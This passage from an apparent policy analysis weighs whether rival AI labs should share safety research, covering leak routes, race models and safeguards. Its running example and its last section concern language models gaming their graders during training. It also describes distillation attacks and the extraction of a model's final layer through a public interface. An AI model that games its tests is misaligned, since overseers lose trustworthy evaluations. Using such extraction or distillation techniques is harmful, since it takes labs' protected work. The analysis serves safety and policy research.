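People who change labs take with them know-how that papers leave out. California, where most of the leading American labs are based, doesn't enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Safety researchers move too. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on controlling future AI systems, joined Anthropic in May 2024, about two weeks after resigning. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, reported in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. Nobody has measured how much capability knowledge moved with these people.

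Labs have had little success in using the courts to stop former staff from taking secrets to rivals. Elon Musk's xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, claiming that former employees had taken confidential information, including source code for its Grok chatbot, to OpenAI. A federal judge dismissed the case in June 2026 and barred xAI from filing it again, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). She found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced one engineer to take secrets, or that he disclosed any in a presentation he gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* adds that xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information from xAI's former staff.

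The ruling suggests that a lab will struggle to win such a case without evidence of what its competitor knew and did, though it doesn't establish that no knowledge was passed on. If an Alder engineer joined Birch and brought along, only in memory, the technique of hiding the tests from the model, Alder would have even less to show a court, because there would be no copied file.

### Distillation

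Distillation is the route with the largest reported volumes. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). It later attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*.

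The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much ability the copier gained, and the accuser is a competitor. The American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI make a similar accusation, though they also have an interest in the contest with China. In a joint advisory of September 2026, they name six Chinese companies and describe distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy. They believe it significantly shortens development and cuts its cost.

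In one example, the agencies report that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Raschka's dates imply that Fable 5 became public around 9 June 2026, and *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot unveiled K3 on 17 July. If the agencies are right, Moonshot collected the data, trained on it and unveiled the new model in less than six weeks.

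However, K3 did not catch up with Fable 5. Raschka puts it 95 days behind the closed models when its weights came out. Moonshot had planned to release them by 27 July, so K3 was roughly level with the closed models of late April. Distillation gave Moonshot examples of good answers, but probably little of Anthropic's knowledge of how to build a model that could write them.

American frontier labs seem less likely to copy each other this way. Their terms of use forbid it, and a lab caught doing it could lose access as well as customers' trust. A route that is open to an outsider such as Moonshot may therefore be largely closed to a partner in a safety alliance, which affects the baseline.

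### Theft

Theft can expose more than any product does. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. Over about a year he had copied more than a thousand confidential files, mostly about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres.

Known thefts from AI labs are probably a small part of the total. In 2023 a hacker got into an internal discussion forum at OpenAI and took details about its technology, but the public learned of it only in July 2024, when The New York Times reported it. There is no good estimate of how much thieves have taken or how much the recipients gained. A safety alliance that stored sensitive findings in a shared system would give thieves another target.

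### Finding it independently

Reasoning models are the best recent indication of how quickly rivals can find a method for themselves. When OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, it said it had used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason at length before answering, but it withheld the details and hid the model's full reasoning from users. Google released an experimental reasoning model about three months later, DeepSeek released R1 after just over four months, and Anthropic followed after five and a half.

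Raschka's figure for R1 is 130 days, the time between o1-preview and R1. That gap isn't a clean measure of how long rediscovery takes, because rivals had been working on similar ideas before September and then learned from OpenAI's release that the approach was worth spending more on. DeepSeek may also have benefited from other models' outputs. The American agencies accuse it of distilling models to train R1 and another model, V3. Most of the models they list came out after January 2025, too late to have contributed to the original R1, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o came out earlier and could have. DeepSeek has denied deliberately training on OpenAI's outputs but accepts that the web pages it used contained some.

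So three to six months is a reasonable guess for how long a major method stays secret when several well-funded labs are already looking for it. A method that nobody else is looking for could stay secret much longer.

### How far behind are the followers?

Measured gaps between models reflect the combined effect of all these routes, along with differences in computing power and skill, so we can't infer from them how long any one technique takes to spread.

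Raschka used the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which combines several tests on a scale meant to allow comparisons over time. For each major open-weight model, he counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high to when the open model's weights were released. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days earlier. The gap grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears, so by 3 December it was 93 days.

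Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, explain the longer gap that the research group Epoch AI found in cybersecurity. On an index of cybersecurity tests, the best open-weight model in mid-October was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, which scored 160. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released in March, scored 157, and GPT-5.5, released in April, scored 162, so the gap was six to seven months. Some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

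The two estimates differ partly because they count from different points. Epoch's includes about two months after GLM-5.3 came out in August. At its release, GLM-5.3 was only about four or five months behind, which is still longer than Kimi's 64 days.

The open-weight models also differ, because Moonshot first offered K3.1 Pro on 23 October, a week after Epoch published its estimate (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The rest of the difference probably comes from the skills tested, since a model can be close to the leaders in general but weaker at hacking. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to a limited group in April, was about seven months ahead of the trend in cybersecurity, according to Epoch AI. That leap explains little of the measured gap, because GPT-5.5 also passed GLM-5.3's level in April.

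Other estimates vary with the choice of tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared release dates in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and found that the gap had narrowed since 2025. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 sets of tests and found a much wider gap on those with private questions. Developers can't train on private questions, so the wider figure may be closer to the truth.

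| Estimate | What the tests covered | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 64 days at release, 93 days a month later |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average since January |
| Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| AISI, 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 through most of 2025 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Various, public tests | 4–6 months |
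| *How far behind are open models?* | Various, private tests | 8–10 months |

Raschka's method can also make a follower look closer than it is. If a new closed model is far better than earlier ones, an open-weight model that barely beats the earlier ones is counted as behind only by the time since the new model's release, even if it scores much lower than the new model. Raschka puts Llama 3.1 405B just 71 days behind in July 2024, which is the time since GPT-4o's release. Using other tests, the research firm SemiAnalysis found that no open-weight model matched GPT-4o until DeepSeek V3 that December, about seven months after GPT-4o came out.

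All these estimates leave out unreleased models. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private, so the gap in what labs know could be wider than the gap between their released models.

### What one leak is worth

The value of a leak depends on when the rival would otherwise have had the same technique:

*Time gained = earliest date the rival would have used the technique anyway − date the leak lets it use the technique*

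Suppose Birch would have found Alder's repaired grader on its own in four months, but a joint safety paper reveals it after one month, in enough detail for Birch to use it immediately. The leak adds only three months of use, because Birch would have had the technique from the fourth month anyway.

Other routes can shrink the gain further. If there is an even chance that an engineer will leave Alder and bring the repair to Birch after two months, Birch would have had it after three months on average without the leak, so the leak saves Birch two months. If the paper describes the repair only loosely and Birch needs another month to make it work, the gain falls to one month.

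Getting one technique three months early also helps a lab much less than being three months ahead overall. If the repair raises the share of programming tasks that Birch's model completes from 60% to 64%, the leak gives Birch those four percentage points three months early, but it doesn't change the many other differences between the two labs' models.

Small leaks can add up, however. If the alliance leaked one such technique every month, and each reached Birch three months early, Birch would always have about three techniques it would otherwise still lack. A lab deciding whether to join should consider this ongoing advantage rather than judge each disclosure separately.

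The calculation leaves out techniques that a rival would never have found and techniques that lead to further discoveries, both of which would make a leak more valuable. Faster research could make a leak less valuable, because if AI systems halve the time a lab needs to find a method, a leak helps for less time. But each month of that help would be worth more, because labs would make more progress in a month.

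### If the other routes close

A low estimate of the harm from a leak depends on rivals soon learning the technique anyway. If labs publish less and guard their methods better, a new link between their research teams could matter more. Suppose secrecy doubles the time Birch would need to find the repair on its own, from four months to eight. The same paper, arriving after one month, would then save Birch seven months instead of three.

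Fairly good evidence indicates that leading labs have become more secretive about how they build models. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size and described its training data. Its 2023 report on GPT-4 withheld the size, hardware and training method, citing competition and safety. In 2024, OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning, again giving competitive advantage as one of its reasons. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had tightened its internal security after DeepSeek's success, including by limiting which employees could discuss certain projects. Google DeepMind has also reportedly delayed the release of strategic papers.

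A broader measure, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, also suggests that AI companies are disclosing less about their models. The index, led by researchers at Stanford, scores companies on how much they disclose, and the average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Some of the fall may not reflect a change in behaviour, because the researchers changed their criteria and the companies covered between the two editions. The index also covers subjects that have little to do with methods, such as how people use the models. And the trend isn't universal, since several Chinese labs still publish detailed technical reports.

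The general gap between leaders and followers has changed little, though we might expect it to have widened if this secrecy were working well. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average gap of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, and Raschka's figure for December is also about three. Perhaps secrecy slows the spread of capabilities by some routes while distillation makes up for it. If so, the labs' joint action against distillation would make leaks from other sources more valuable.

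Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview in April 2026 so that defenders could fix software before attackers had a similar tool, but this gave them only limited time. By September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, had found that GLM-5.3 could also build complete cyberattacks by itself. Anthropic was restricting who could use a model, so this case is only indirect evidence about secret methods.

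The concern about leaks is most convincing for methods that leave little trace in a model's answers, such as a way to predict which training runs will fail. A rival can't learn much about such a method through distillation, and can't learn it from an open-weight model. Engineers working on joint safety research would be among the few people outside the lab with a chance to learn it.

### Who gains most

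A partner lab would probably gain more than a distant follower from the same leak, because it hears sooner and can act on the information. These invented figures, in months, show how the gain depends on when a lab hears and its ability to act.

| Recipient | Would find the technique alone | Learns of it through the leak | Needs to apply it | Gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birch, a partner | 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
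| Cedar, a close rival outside the alliance | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| A distant follower | 12 | 2 | 9 | 1 |

The last row depends heavily on the assumption that the follower takes nine months to apply the technique. If it took three, it would gain seven months, more than anyone else in the table. The outsider with the most to gain is therefore one that is slower to find its own ideas but has the computing power and experienced staff to use other people's ideas well. Moonshot may fit that description if the accusations about Kimi K3 are true.

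Distant followers also have easier ways to improve. They can download an open-weight model or distil a closed one, gaining working abilities without having to understand an unfamiliar training method. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the future of open models depends more on economics than on ability, and that closed labs could pull ahead by training on feedback from their users. A leaked technique would not give a follower revenue or users.

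The leading labs are already close in capability. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 169 on Epoch's general index, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, according to Mantell and Stewart. Earlier in the year, Epoch had equated an 8-point gap with about four months, so a 3-point gap would be roughly six weeks. A technique that arrived three months early could therefore affect which lab had the best model for a while.

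## When does the safety gained outweigh the capability leaked?

Sharing safety research reduces overall danger if it prevents more harm than the leaked capabilities cause. Economists and AI researchers have modeled parts of this trade-off mathematically. Their models show what the outcome depends on, but they can't determine whether a real alliance would be worthwhile, because nobody has measured the most important quantities.

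### A break-even example

Suppose that Alder is ahead of Birch, and that the chance of an AI disaster is 20% if the two labs share nothing. Sharing their safety research would cut it to 14%. But Birch would also learn some of Alder's methods and start to catch up, which would put Alder under more pressure to cut corners. Suppose each month of lead that Alder loses adds 2 percentage points to the danger:

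*Chance of disaster with sharing = 14% + 2 points × months of lead lost*

Without sharing, the chance of disaster is 20%. If the labs share their research and Alder loses two months as a result, the chance falls to 18%. If Alder loses four months, it rises to 22%. Sharing lowers the risk only if Alder loses less than three months.

A fairly small error can reverse the answer. Suppose the shared research is less useful than expected and cuts the danger only to 17%. Losing two months of lead then raises it to 21%, so the same exchange does more harm than good. The break-even point has fallen to a month and a half of lost lead.

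These are months of overall lead, which a single leaked technique would reduce only slightly. If the labs are only about six weeks apart, as some leading labs seem to be, Alder could lose at most those six weeks, which would add 3 points, half of what sharing saves. Sharing could then do net harm only if Birch went on to overtake Alder and was less careful.

The calculation leaves out Alder's commercial losses. Alder might therefore refuse an exchange that would make everyone safer, including itself.

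### How leaks affect the amount of research

The example treats the amount of research labs do as fixed, but a lab may do less if its rivals will benefit from it. *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988) presents a simple model of this problem, in which two companies sell the same product. Each decides how much research to do, and then how much to produce. Research lowers a company's own cost per unit, and a share of that saving, β (beta), leaks to the other company for free. β ranges from 0, where nothing leaks, to 1, where everything does.

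If Alder and Birch were these two companies, a discovery by Birch would affect Alder as follows:

1. The price is *a − b × total output*, where *a* is the most any customer would pay and *b* is how fast the price falls as the companies sell more.
2. Alder chooses the output that earns it the most, given what Birch produces. That output is *(a − Alder's cost − b × Birch's output) ÷ 2b*. Birch follows the same rule.
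3. Solving the two equations together gives *Alder's output = (a − 2 × Alder's cost + Birch's cost) ÷ 3b*.
4. Birch now makes a discovery that lowers its own cost by $1, and the leak lowers Alder's cost by β dollars. The top of the fraction gains 2β and loses 1, so Alder's output rises only if β is more than one half.

For example, suppose *b* is 1 and Birch's discovery saves it $30 a unit. If 30% of the saving leaks, Alder's cost falls by $9, but Alder still sells 4 fewer units because Birch has become a stronger competitor. If 70% leaks, Alder sells 4 more.

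The same threshold determines whether joint research increases total effort. In this model, cooperating companies set their research budgets to maximise their combined profit, but still compete for customers. A company planning alone ignores how its research affects its competitor's profit. If more than half of each saving leaks, research by one company raises the other's profit, so cooperating companies do more research. If less than half leaks, they do less, because much of the benefit of each company's research comes at the other's expense. This table shows the model's results for one set of invented values.

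| Share of each saving that leaks (β) | Saving from each company's own research, budgets set separately | Saving from each company's own research, budgets set jointly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $26 | $16 |
| 0.5 | $22 | $22 |
| 0.8 | $18 | $31 |

When the companies plan separately, bigger leaks discourage research. But each company also receives more from the other, so its total saving is about $32 per unit whether β is 0.2 or 0.8. Labs that leaked more might therefore do less capability research without slowing progress much. In the model, companies can use leaked knowledge without effort. If they need to do research to understand it, as Cohen and Levinthal argue, labs might not even cut back.

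Joining an alliance probably raises β. In a correction to their paper, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) note that more knowledge leaks between members of a research agreement than between other companies, and that general research leaks more easily than work on a specific product. But a safety alliance wouldn't normally set its members' capability budgets, so the last column of the table is mainly a warning about broader agreements.

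The threshold falls if the research produces safety. In the original model, Alder loses sales because Birch's discovery makes it a stronger competitor. A safer Birch might also win customers, but it would be less likely to cause an accident that hurts Alder too. Suppose this shared benefit offsets 60% of the harm to Alder. In step 4, we then compare 2β with 0.4 instead of 1, and Alder gains if more than a fifth of the knowledge leaks. If the shared benefit offsets all of the harm, Alder gains from any leak at all.

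Labs that plan separately would then do too little safety research, because each would ignore the benefit to the other. They would do more if they planned together. Alder's repaired grader falls between the two cases because it prevents cheating and improves a product that Birch sells.

### How a smaller lead affects caution

The cost of a leak in the break-even example depends on the claim that a smaller lead makes a lab less careful. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, explain why it might. They imagine several teams racing to build the first extremely powerful AI, under these assumptions:

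- Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1.
- A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down. The highest score wins.
- The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works safely. Otherwise there is a disaster.
- Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus "enmity". If enmity is 1, a team thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

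If the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level follows a simple rule, up to a maximum of 1:

*Leader's safety level = lead ÷ enmity*

Suppose the leader chooses safety level *s*. The second team can win only by choosing a level just below *s* minus the lead, and that level is also its chance of succeeding safely. If it lets the leader win, its expected value is *s* × (1 − enmity). The two options are equally good when *s* equals the lead divided by enmity. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would drop more of its own precautions and overtake.

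Suppose the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 0.6. The leader's safety level is then 0.5, which means a 50% chance of disaster. If a leak cuts the lead to 0.2, the chance of disaster rises to 67%. But Armstrong and colleagues suggest that sharing technologies or discoveries could also reduce enmity. If the exchange lowers enmity to 0.4, the leader's safety level returns to 0.5. In this model, a leak doesn't raise the chance of disaster as long as enmity falls by at least the same proportion as the lead.

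Extra competitors usually increase the danger. With enmity at 1 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 2, the formulas give a 42% chance of disaster for two teams that know each other's capabilities, and 53% for three. With a third team, the top two are more likely to be close in capability. A leak that helped Cedar catch up could therefore be dangerous even if Alder kept its lead over Birch.

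### Should rivals know each other's capabilities?

Sharing safety tests can tell a rival how capable a lab's models are, and formal models of AI races give conflicting results on whether this is dangerous. In the two-team example from Armstrong and colleagues, there is no risk of disaster if the teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if each knows both. Teams that discover they are close in capability have a strong reason to drop precautions.

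Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, show that this result depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. They add luck to the model:

*Chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−decisiveness × lead in score))*

With a lead of 0.1, a team wins about 62% of the time if decisiveness is 5, and 88% if it is 20. When decisiveness is low, luck matters a lot, so cutting corners improves a team's chances too little to justify the extra danger.

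Rivals that learn they are far apart in capability can relax, while rivals that learn they are close compete harder. In the main numerical example, where enmity is 0.9, openness is safer than secrecy when decisiveness is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is higher. If AI labs are in a close race and can reliably turn extra effort into a win, they are in the range where openness is more dangerous.

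Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders exaggerated their progress, and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. The United States hurried to build its own, and by 1961 it had 40 while the Soviet Union had four. The case shows that ignorance can drive a race, but it's a weak test of the model because the researchers chose their examples to illustrate it.

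A newer model, in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), gives a stronger reason for openness. In it, two companies can speed up or slow down at any time. Safety improves at a steady rate, and both companies face danger once the leader's capability gets ahead of it. Each company may hold back if it can see that the other is doing the same. If companies can hide new AI models for a while before releasing them, one that stops holding back can build a bigger lead before its rival responds, so restraint is harder to sustain.

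The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their precautions once and can't respond to each other, so learning that a rival is close only gives them a reason to hurry. Real labs make these choices repeatedly over several years, so the newer model seems closer to their situation. If so, test results that reveal how strong Alder's models are could both help Birch compete and help the labs slow down together.

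### When better safety methods encourage more risk

A lab can respond to a better safety method by taking more risk. Modeling Cooperation, which built an interactive version of a model by Robert Trager and four colleagues, compares this to some people driving less carefully when they wear a seat belt. Seat belts still usually help, but in a competitive industry the extra risk could cancel the safety method's whole benefit.

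In the model, each lab chooses between safety and performance. A new safety method makes an AI system of any given performance less dangerous. Birch can keep the added safety, or it can build a more powerful system that is about as dangerous as the old one. The second option is more attractive if Birch expects Alder to take it too. *Notes on risk compensation* distinguishes this from the case where a lab that gets safety work from outside does less of its own, though Birch could do both.

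This is one way the 14% in the break-even example could become 17%. The shared research might work exactly as Alder expected, but the labs might cancel half of its benefit by using it to build riskier models.

Labs that already build the most powerful models they can are an exception. They can't easily trade extra safety for more performance, so better safety methods do reduce the risk. Modeling Cooperation therefore suggests that safety research may help most when developers care little about safety. More careful developers have been holding back, so a small improvement may tempt them to hold back less, though a large enough one would still make them safer. In the model, better methods can also raise the total risk, but only under assumptions that Modeling Cooperation considers very unlikely.

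In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, faster progress in safety makes it easier for companies to hold back, partly because a company that pauses can safely continue sooner. But even very fast safety progress doesn't rule out a race, because both companies may race if each expects the other to.

These results don't directly contradict each other. Trager and his colleagues consider how much risk a lab accepts when it builds a system, while Fudenberg and Koh consider whether companies will wait for safety to catch up. A shared safety method seems more likely to have its full safety benefit if the labs also agree not to move faster because of it.

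### When technology is the price of restraint

In some bargains, the leader deliberately shares capabilities. Stafford and Trager analyse one in *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks that countries don't divert it to weapons. In their model, a laggard agrees not to pursue one dangerous kind of technology, and in return the leader shares other technical discoveries.

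For example, Birch could promise not to build AI that conducts its own research without supervision, and Alder could give it better methods for training medical models in return. Alder would be trading these capabilities for Birch's promise, so they wouldn't count as spillover. The trade might also justify Alder losing more of its lead. If the promise and the shared safety research together cut the chance of disaster from 20% to 8%, Alder could give up almost six months of its lead before the loss outweighed the benefit.

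Alder could offer Birch money instead, but once Birch had fallen far behind, Alder might stop paying. Stafford and Trager argue that sharing technology solves this problem because it keeps the laggard able to resume racing if the leader breaks its word. Birch's continued strength, which is a danger in a simple race, therefore helps enforce the agreement. The bargain can work even when neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

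If the rewards for winning are high, this kind of bargain can prevent a race only when the gap between the labs is neither too large nor too small. This is probably because a lab far behind poses little threat and so has little to offer, while one very close behind has too good a chance of winning to give up. The leading AI labs may be too close to each other for such a bargain. One of them might more easily reach a bargain with a lab several months behind.

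Sharing the profits of success could also reduce the incentive to rush. In *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026), the lab that finishes second receives a share of the winner's prize. Being first is worth the extra cost only if:

*Prize > cost of being first ÷ [chance of success × (1 − 2 × second lab's share)]*

If the chance of success is 80%, the prize has to be more than 1.25 times the cost when the second lab gets nothing, and more than 2.5 times the cost when it gets a quarter of the prize. The harm from a disaster doesn't appear in this formula, because a disaster would hurt both labs whichever of them caused it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly concludes that labs can rush even if they fully account for their own losses from a catastrophe, and that sharing the prize can prevent this.

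Safety research can help sustain an agreement to pause capabilities work. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that have made such an agreement. Their computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the later a country secretly resumed work, the faster it would catch up. The other country would have less time to respond, and deterring a breach would need more and more monitoring. In Gan's example, the monitoring is no longer worthwhile after about 19 months. If the countries also do equal amounts of safety research and verify it, they have more to gain from cooperating, and the agreement remains worthwhile for about 25 months.

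### Is a lead good for safety?

A lead gives a careful developer time to slow down without falling behind. In Gan's model, a country that is six months ahead can pause for about twelve months before its rival catches up. The rival makes most of its progress by learning from the leader, so it slows down as there is less left to learn. If the rival learned half as fast, the leader could pause for about fifteen months.

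But a lead helps only if the leading company uses it to be careful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that companies need to improve capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. A company that used its lead to get further ahead would gain no time for caution.

The value of a lead also depends on what happens after the leader succeeds. In Gan's main scenario, the first country to finish can end the danger from the other, perhaps by stopping its programme. The chance of catastrophe is then 29% with the leader's pause. Halving the rival's learning lowers this to 18% if the leader uses the extra time to pause for longer. Leaks of capability knowledge are therefore quite harmful in this scenario.

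If the rival instead continues until it finishes too, its own safety matters much more. This table gives the chance of catastrophe in that case.

| What the leader does | Rival relies on its own safety research | Rival also adopts half of the leader's safety progress |
|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 99% | 94% |
| Pauses for twelve months and does safety research | 94% | 47% |

In a deliberately dangerous scenario, meant as an illustration and not a forecast, sharing safety knowledge halves the danger if the leader has paused to produce more of it, but hardly helps if both countries race. The scenario still reflects a real disagreement, because people who expect the winner to protect everyone else will want to guard its lead, while those who expect rivals to keep building will care more about what those rivals know.

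A winner that could stop every rival's programme would also have enormous power. On this view, a smaller lead is safer because it prevents one company or government from dominating the others. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), which draws on simulation games, reports that good outcomes often require agreements that protect the autonomy and values of states with opposing ideologies. It adds that such agreements would be very hard to guarantee. Rivals that remain strong depend on them less.

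Many race models favour a lead partly because they include accidents but leave out abuses of power. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, for example, concludes that monopolies are good for safety because competition encourages risk-taking. That may be true of accidents, but it leaves open whether anyone could restrain the monopolist.

A large lead may not prevent accidents. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe earlier work by Eoghan Stafford and others, which found that a larger lead lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. A lab that strongly fears a rival's victory may take desperate risks to avoid it, and the rival's growing power could cause that fear.

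We can add this concern to the break-even example by counting a dangerous seizure of power as a disaster. Suppose each month of lead that Alder loses still adds 2 points of accident risk but removes 1.5 points of risk from concentrated power. Each lost month then adds a net half point of risk, so sharing increases the total risk only if Alder loses more than twelve months. If each lost month removed more than 2 points of risk from concentrated power, losing some of the lead would make everyone safer even without the benefits of the shared research.

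### What nobody has measured

Nobody has measured the two main numbers in the break-even example: how much shared safety research lowers the chance of disaster, and how much each lost month of lead raises it. Tests can show that a method makes a model cheat less often, but not how often the cheating would have led to a disaster. Researchers also have no similar AI races with leads of different lengths to compare.

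Several other quantities are equally uncertain:

- **The size of the leak.** Nobody knows what share of a lab's capability knowledge reaches its partners through safety work. In Gan's model, a follower initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader, but that figure comes from the assumptions of the scenario.
- **The response to safer methods.** Labs might use a shared method to reduce risk, to build more powerful models or to save money on their own safety research.
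- **The nature of the race.** Enmity and decisiveness have no agreed units outside the models, and labs may disagree about both.
- **The use of a lead.** A company can say that it would slow down if it were far enough ahead, but outsiders can't observe what it would do until that happens.

The labs' response to safer methods is probably the easiest of these to study. If Alder gave Birch its repaired grader, an evaluator with access to both labs could record whether Birch's models cheated less, whether Birch brought forward its next release, and whether it moved people off its own safety team. From a few such records, the evaluator could tell how much of the intended safety benefit remained, though not the chance of disaster.

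## Can rules and institutions keep an alliance to safety alone?

Labs can't calculate in advance whether the benefits of sharing safety research will outweigh the harm from leaks, but they can design the exchange to leak less. Each of the usual precautions, from narrow contracts to independent testers, stops only some leaks, and most also reduce what the labs learn about safety. The evidence for these precautions comes mainly from other industries.

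American antitrust (competition) law discourages rivals from sharing some kinds of information, and it can also penalise them for shutting others out.

### Limits on subjects and staff

A written scope lists the subjects that partners may discuss and how they may use what they hear. It is easy to set up, and it mainly stops open-ended requests. If the agreement between Alder and Birch covers cheating during training, a Birch engineer who asks how many chips Alder used is clearly outside the scope. Partners can probably respect a line between two technologies, as in Oxley and Wada's joint ventures, but not one between the safety and commercial uses of the repaired grader. A strict agenda also leads to fewer unexpected discoveries.

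The smaller clauses in an agreement can matter as much as its list of subjects. Many non-disclosure agreements between technology companies contain a "residuals" clause, which lets the recipient's staff use anything they can remember without notes. An idea as short as hiding the tests from the model is easy to remember, so this clause would leave it unprotected. Alder should insist on removing the clause.

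Assigning separate staff to the shared work is meant to stop a partner from using what it learns there in its other projects. American courts rely on a similar rule in patent lawsuits. Lawyers who read a rival's confidential technical documents are often barred from drafting patents in the same field, typically until a year or two after the case. Judges apply this rule even to honest lawyers because they doubt that anyone can ignore what they have learned.

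Separating teams limits the spread of details more than the spread of ideas. In 1984 Phoenix Technologies wanted to sell a substitute for the BIOS, the built-in program that starts an IBM personal computer. Some of its engineers studied IBM's code and described what it did, and someone who had never seen the code wrote a new program from that description. This separation kept IBM's code out of the new program, as copyright law required. But the description contained everything a competitor needed, and IBM soon faced many compatible computers.

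Birch's wall could similarly keep Alder's transcripts from its commercial team, but a one-page summary of the repair would have to pass through. Separation also makes scarce safety researchers less useful to both teams, because they can't talk to the training team.

### Letting someone else look

A neutral body can collect raw data from each lab and return only its findings. This protects best against leaks of model-specific secrets, because it keeps transcripts, training curves and unreleased models away from the other labs. NASA and MITRE have handled airlines' reports this way for years, though an AI lab has more technical secrets to lose than an airline does. The weak point is the body, which holds several labs' secrets at once.

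Combining data hides what each contributor supplied only if there are enough contributors. From 1996 until they withdrew the policy in 2023, the American antitrust agencies told hospitals and doctors when they could safely take part in surveys of prices and pay. A third party had to run the survey, and the data had to be more than three months old. At least five providers had to contribute to each published figure, with none supplying more than a quarter of it. A body serving only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could not have met that standard.

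Cryptography can reduce the need to trust the body. In secure multi-party computation, participants scramble their data so that computers can calculate a total without revealing any single entry. Boston employers used it in 2016 to measure the gap between men's and women's pay without disclosing their payrolls. The technique suits simple statistics, but it can't replace an expert who reads a transcript and notices something strange.

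Testing through an interface protects training methods fairly well, because the partner sees a model's answers but not its weights (the trained parameters) or how the lab trained it. OpenAI and Anthropic used this approach in 2025. If a partner tried to distil the model on a large scale, the owner could probably detect it from its logs.

Outsiders can learn more through an interface than its owner intends. In 2024 a team led by Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind recovered the final layer of two older OpenAI models through the public interface, for less than $20. OpenAI changed the interface after the team warned the company. The larger problem with giving outsiders only an interface is that it makes faults hard to explain. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued the same year that auditors need access to a model's internals and training records, because they can miss serious problems if they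 only question the model.

### Delay and publication

Labs can also control when others learn of a finding, as software companies routinely do with security flaws. Whoever finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and publishes it after a fixed period, often 90 days.

Competitors have jointly kept such a secret for longer. In June 2017, Google researchers told the chip companies Intel, AMD and Arm about flaws, later named Spectre and Meltdown, in most modern processors. Microsoft, Apple and Amazon joined the group that prepared the fixes. The flaws became public seven months later, six days before the planned date, after outsiders noticed unusual changes to the Linux operating system. Many smaller cloud companies first learned of them then and had to improvise defences within days.

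Delay is less suitable for a repair that also improves capabilities. If Birch would need four months to repair the grader on its own, Alder could wait four months and give away almost no advantage. But Birch's models would keep cheating during that time, so each month of delay would protect Alder's lead but also postpone the safety benefit. Alder could partly avoid this by sending the warning and the detection method immediately and the repair later.

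If partners publish everything they share, they gain no advantage over other labs, and independent researchers can check the results. Publication may also reduce leaks between the partners, since a company can review a paper before release more easily than it can review a conversation. But any useful technique then reaches every lab, including those that care only about building stronger models. Publication therefore suits warnings, tests and theory better than training methods. Labs would also probably share less if they had to publish everything they shared.

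### How two labs could compare their models' cheating

Suppose Alder and Birch want to know how often their models game their grading, whether this becomes more common during training, and what reduces it. They could use programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues built a set of such tasks in 2025. The figures below are invented.

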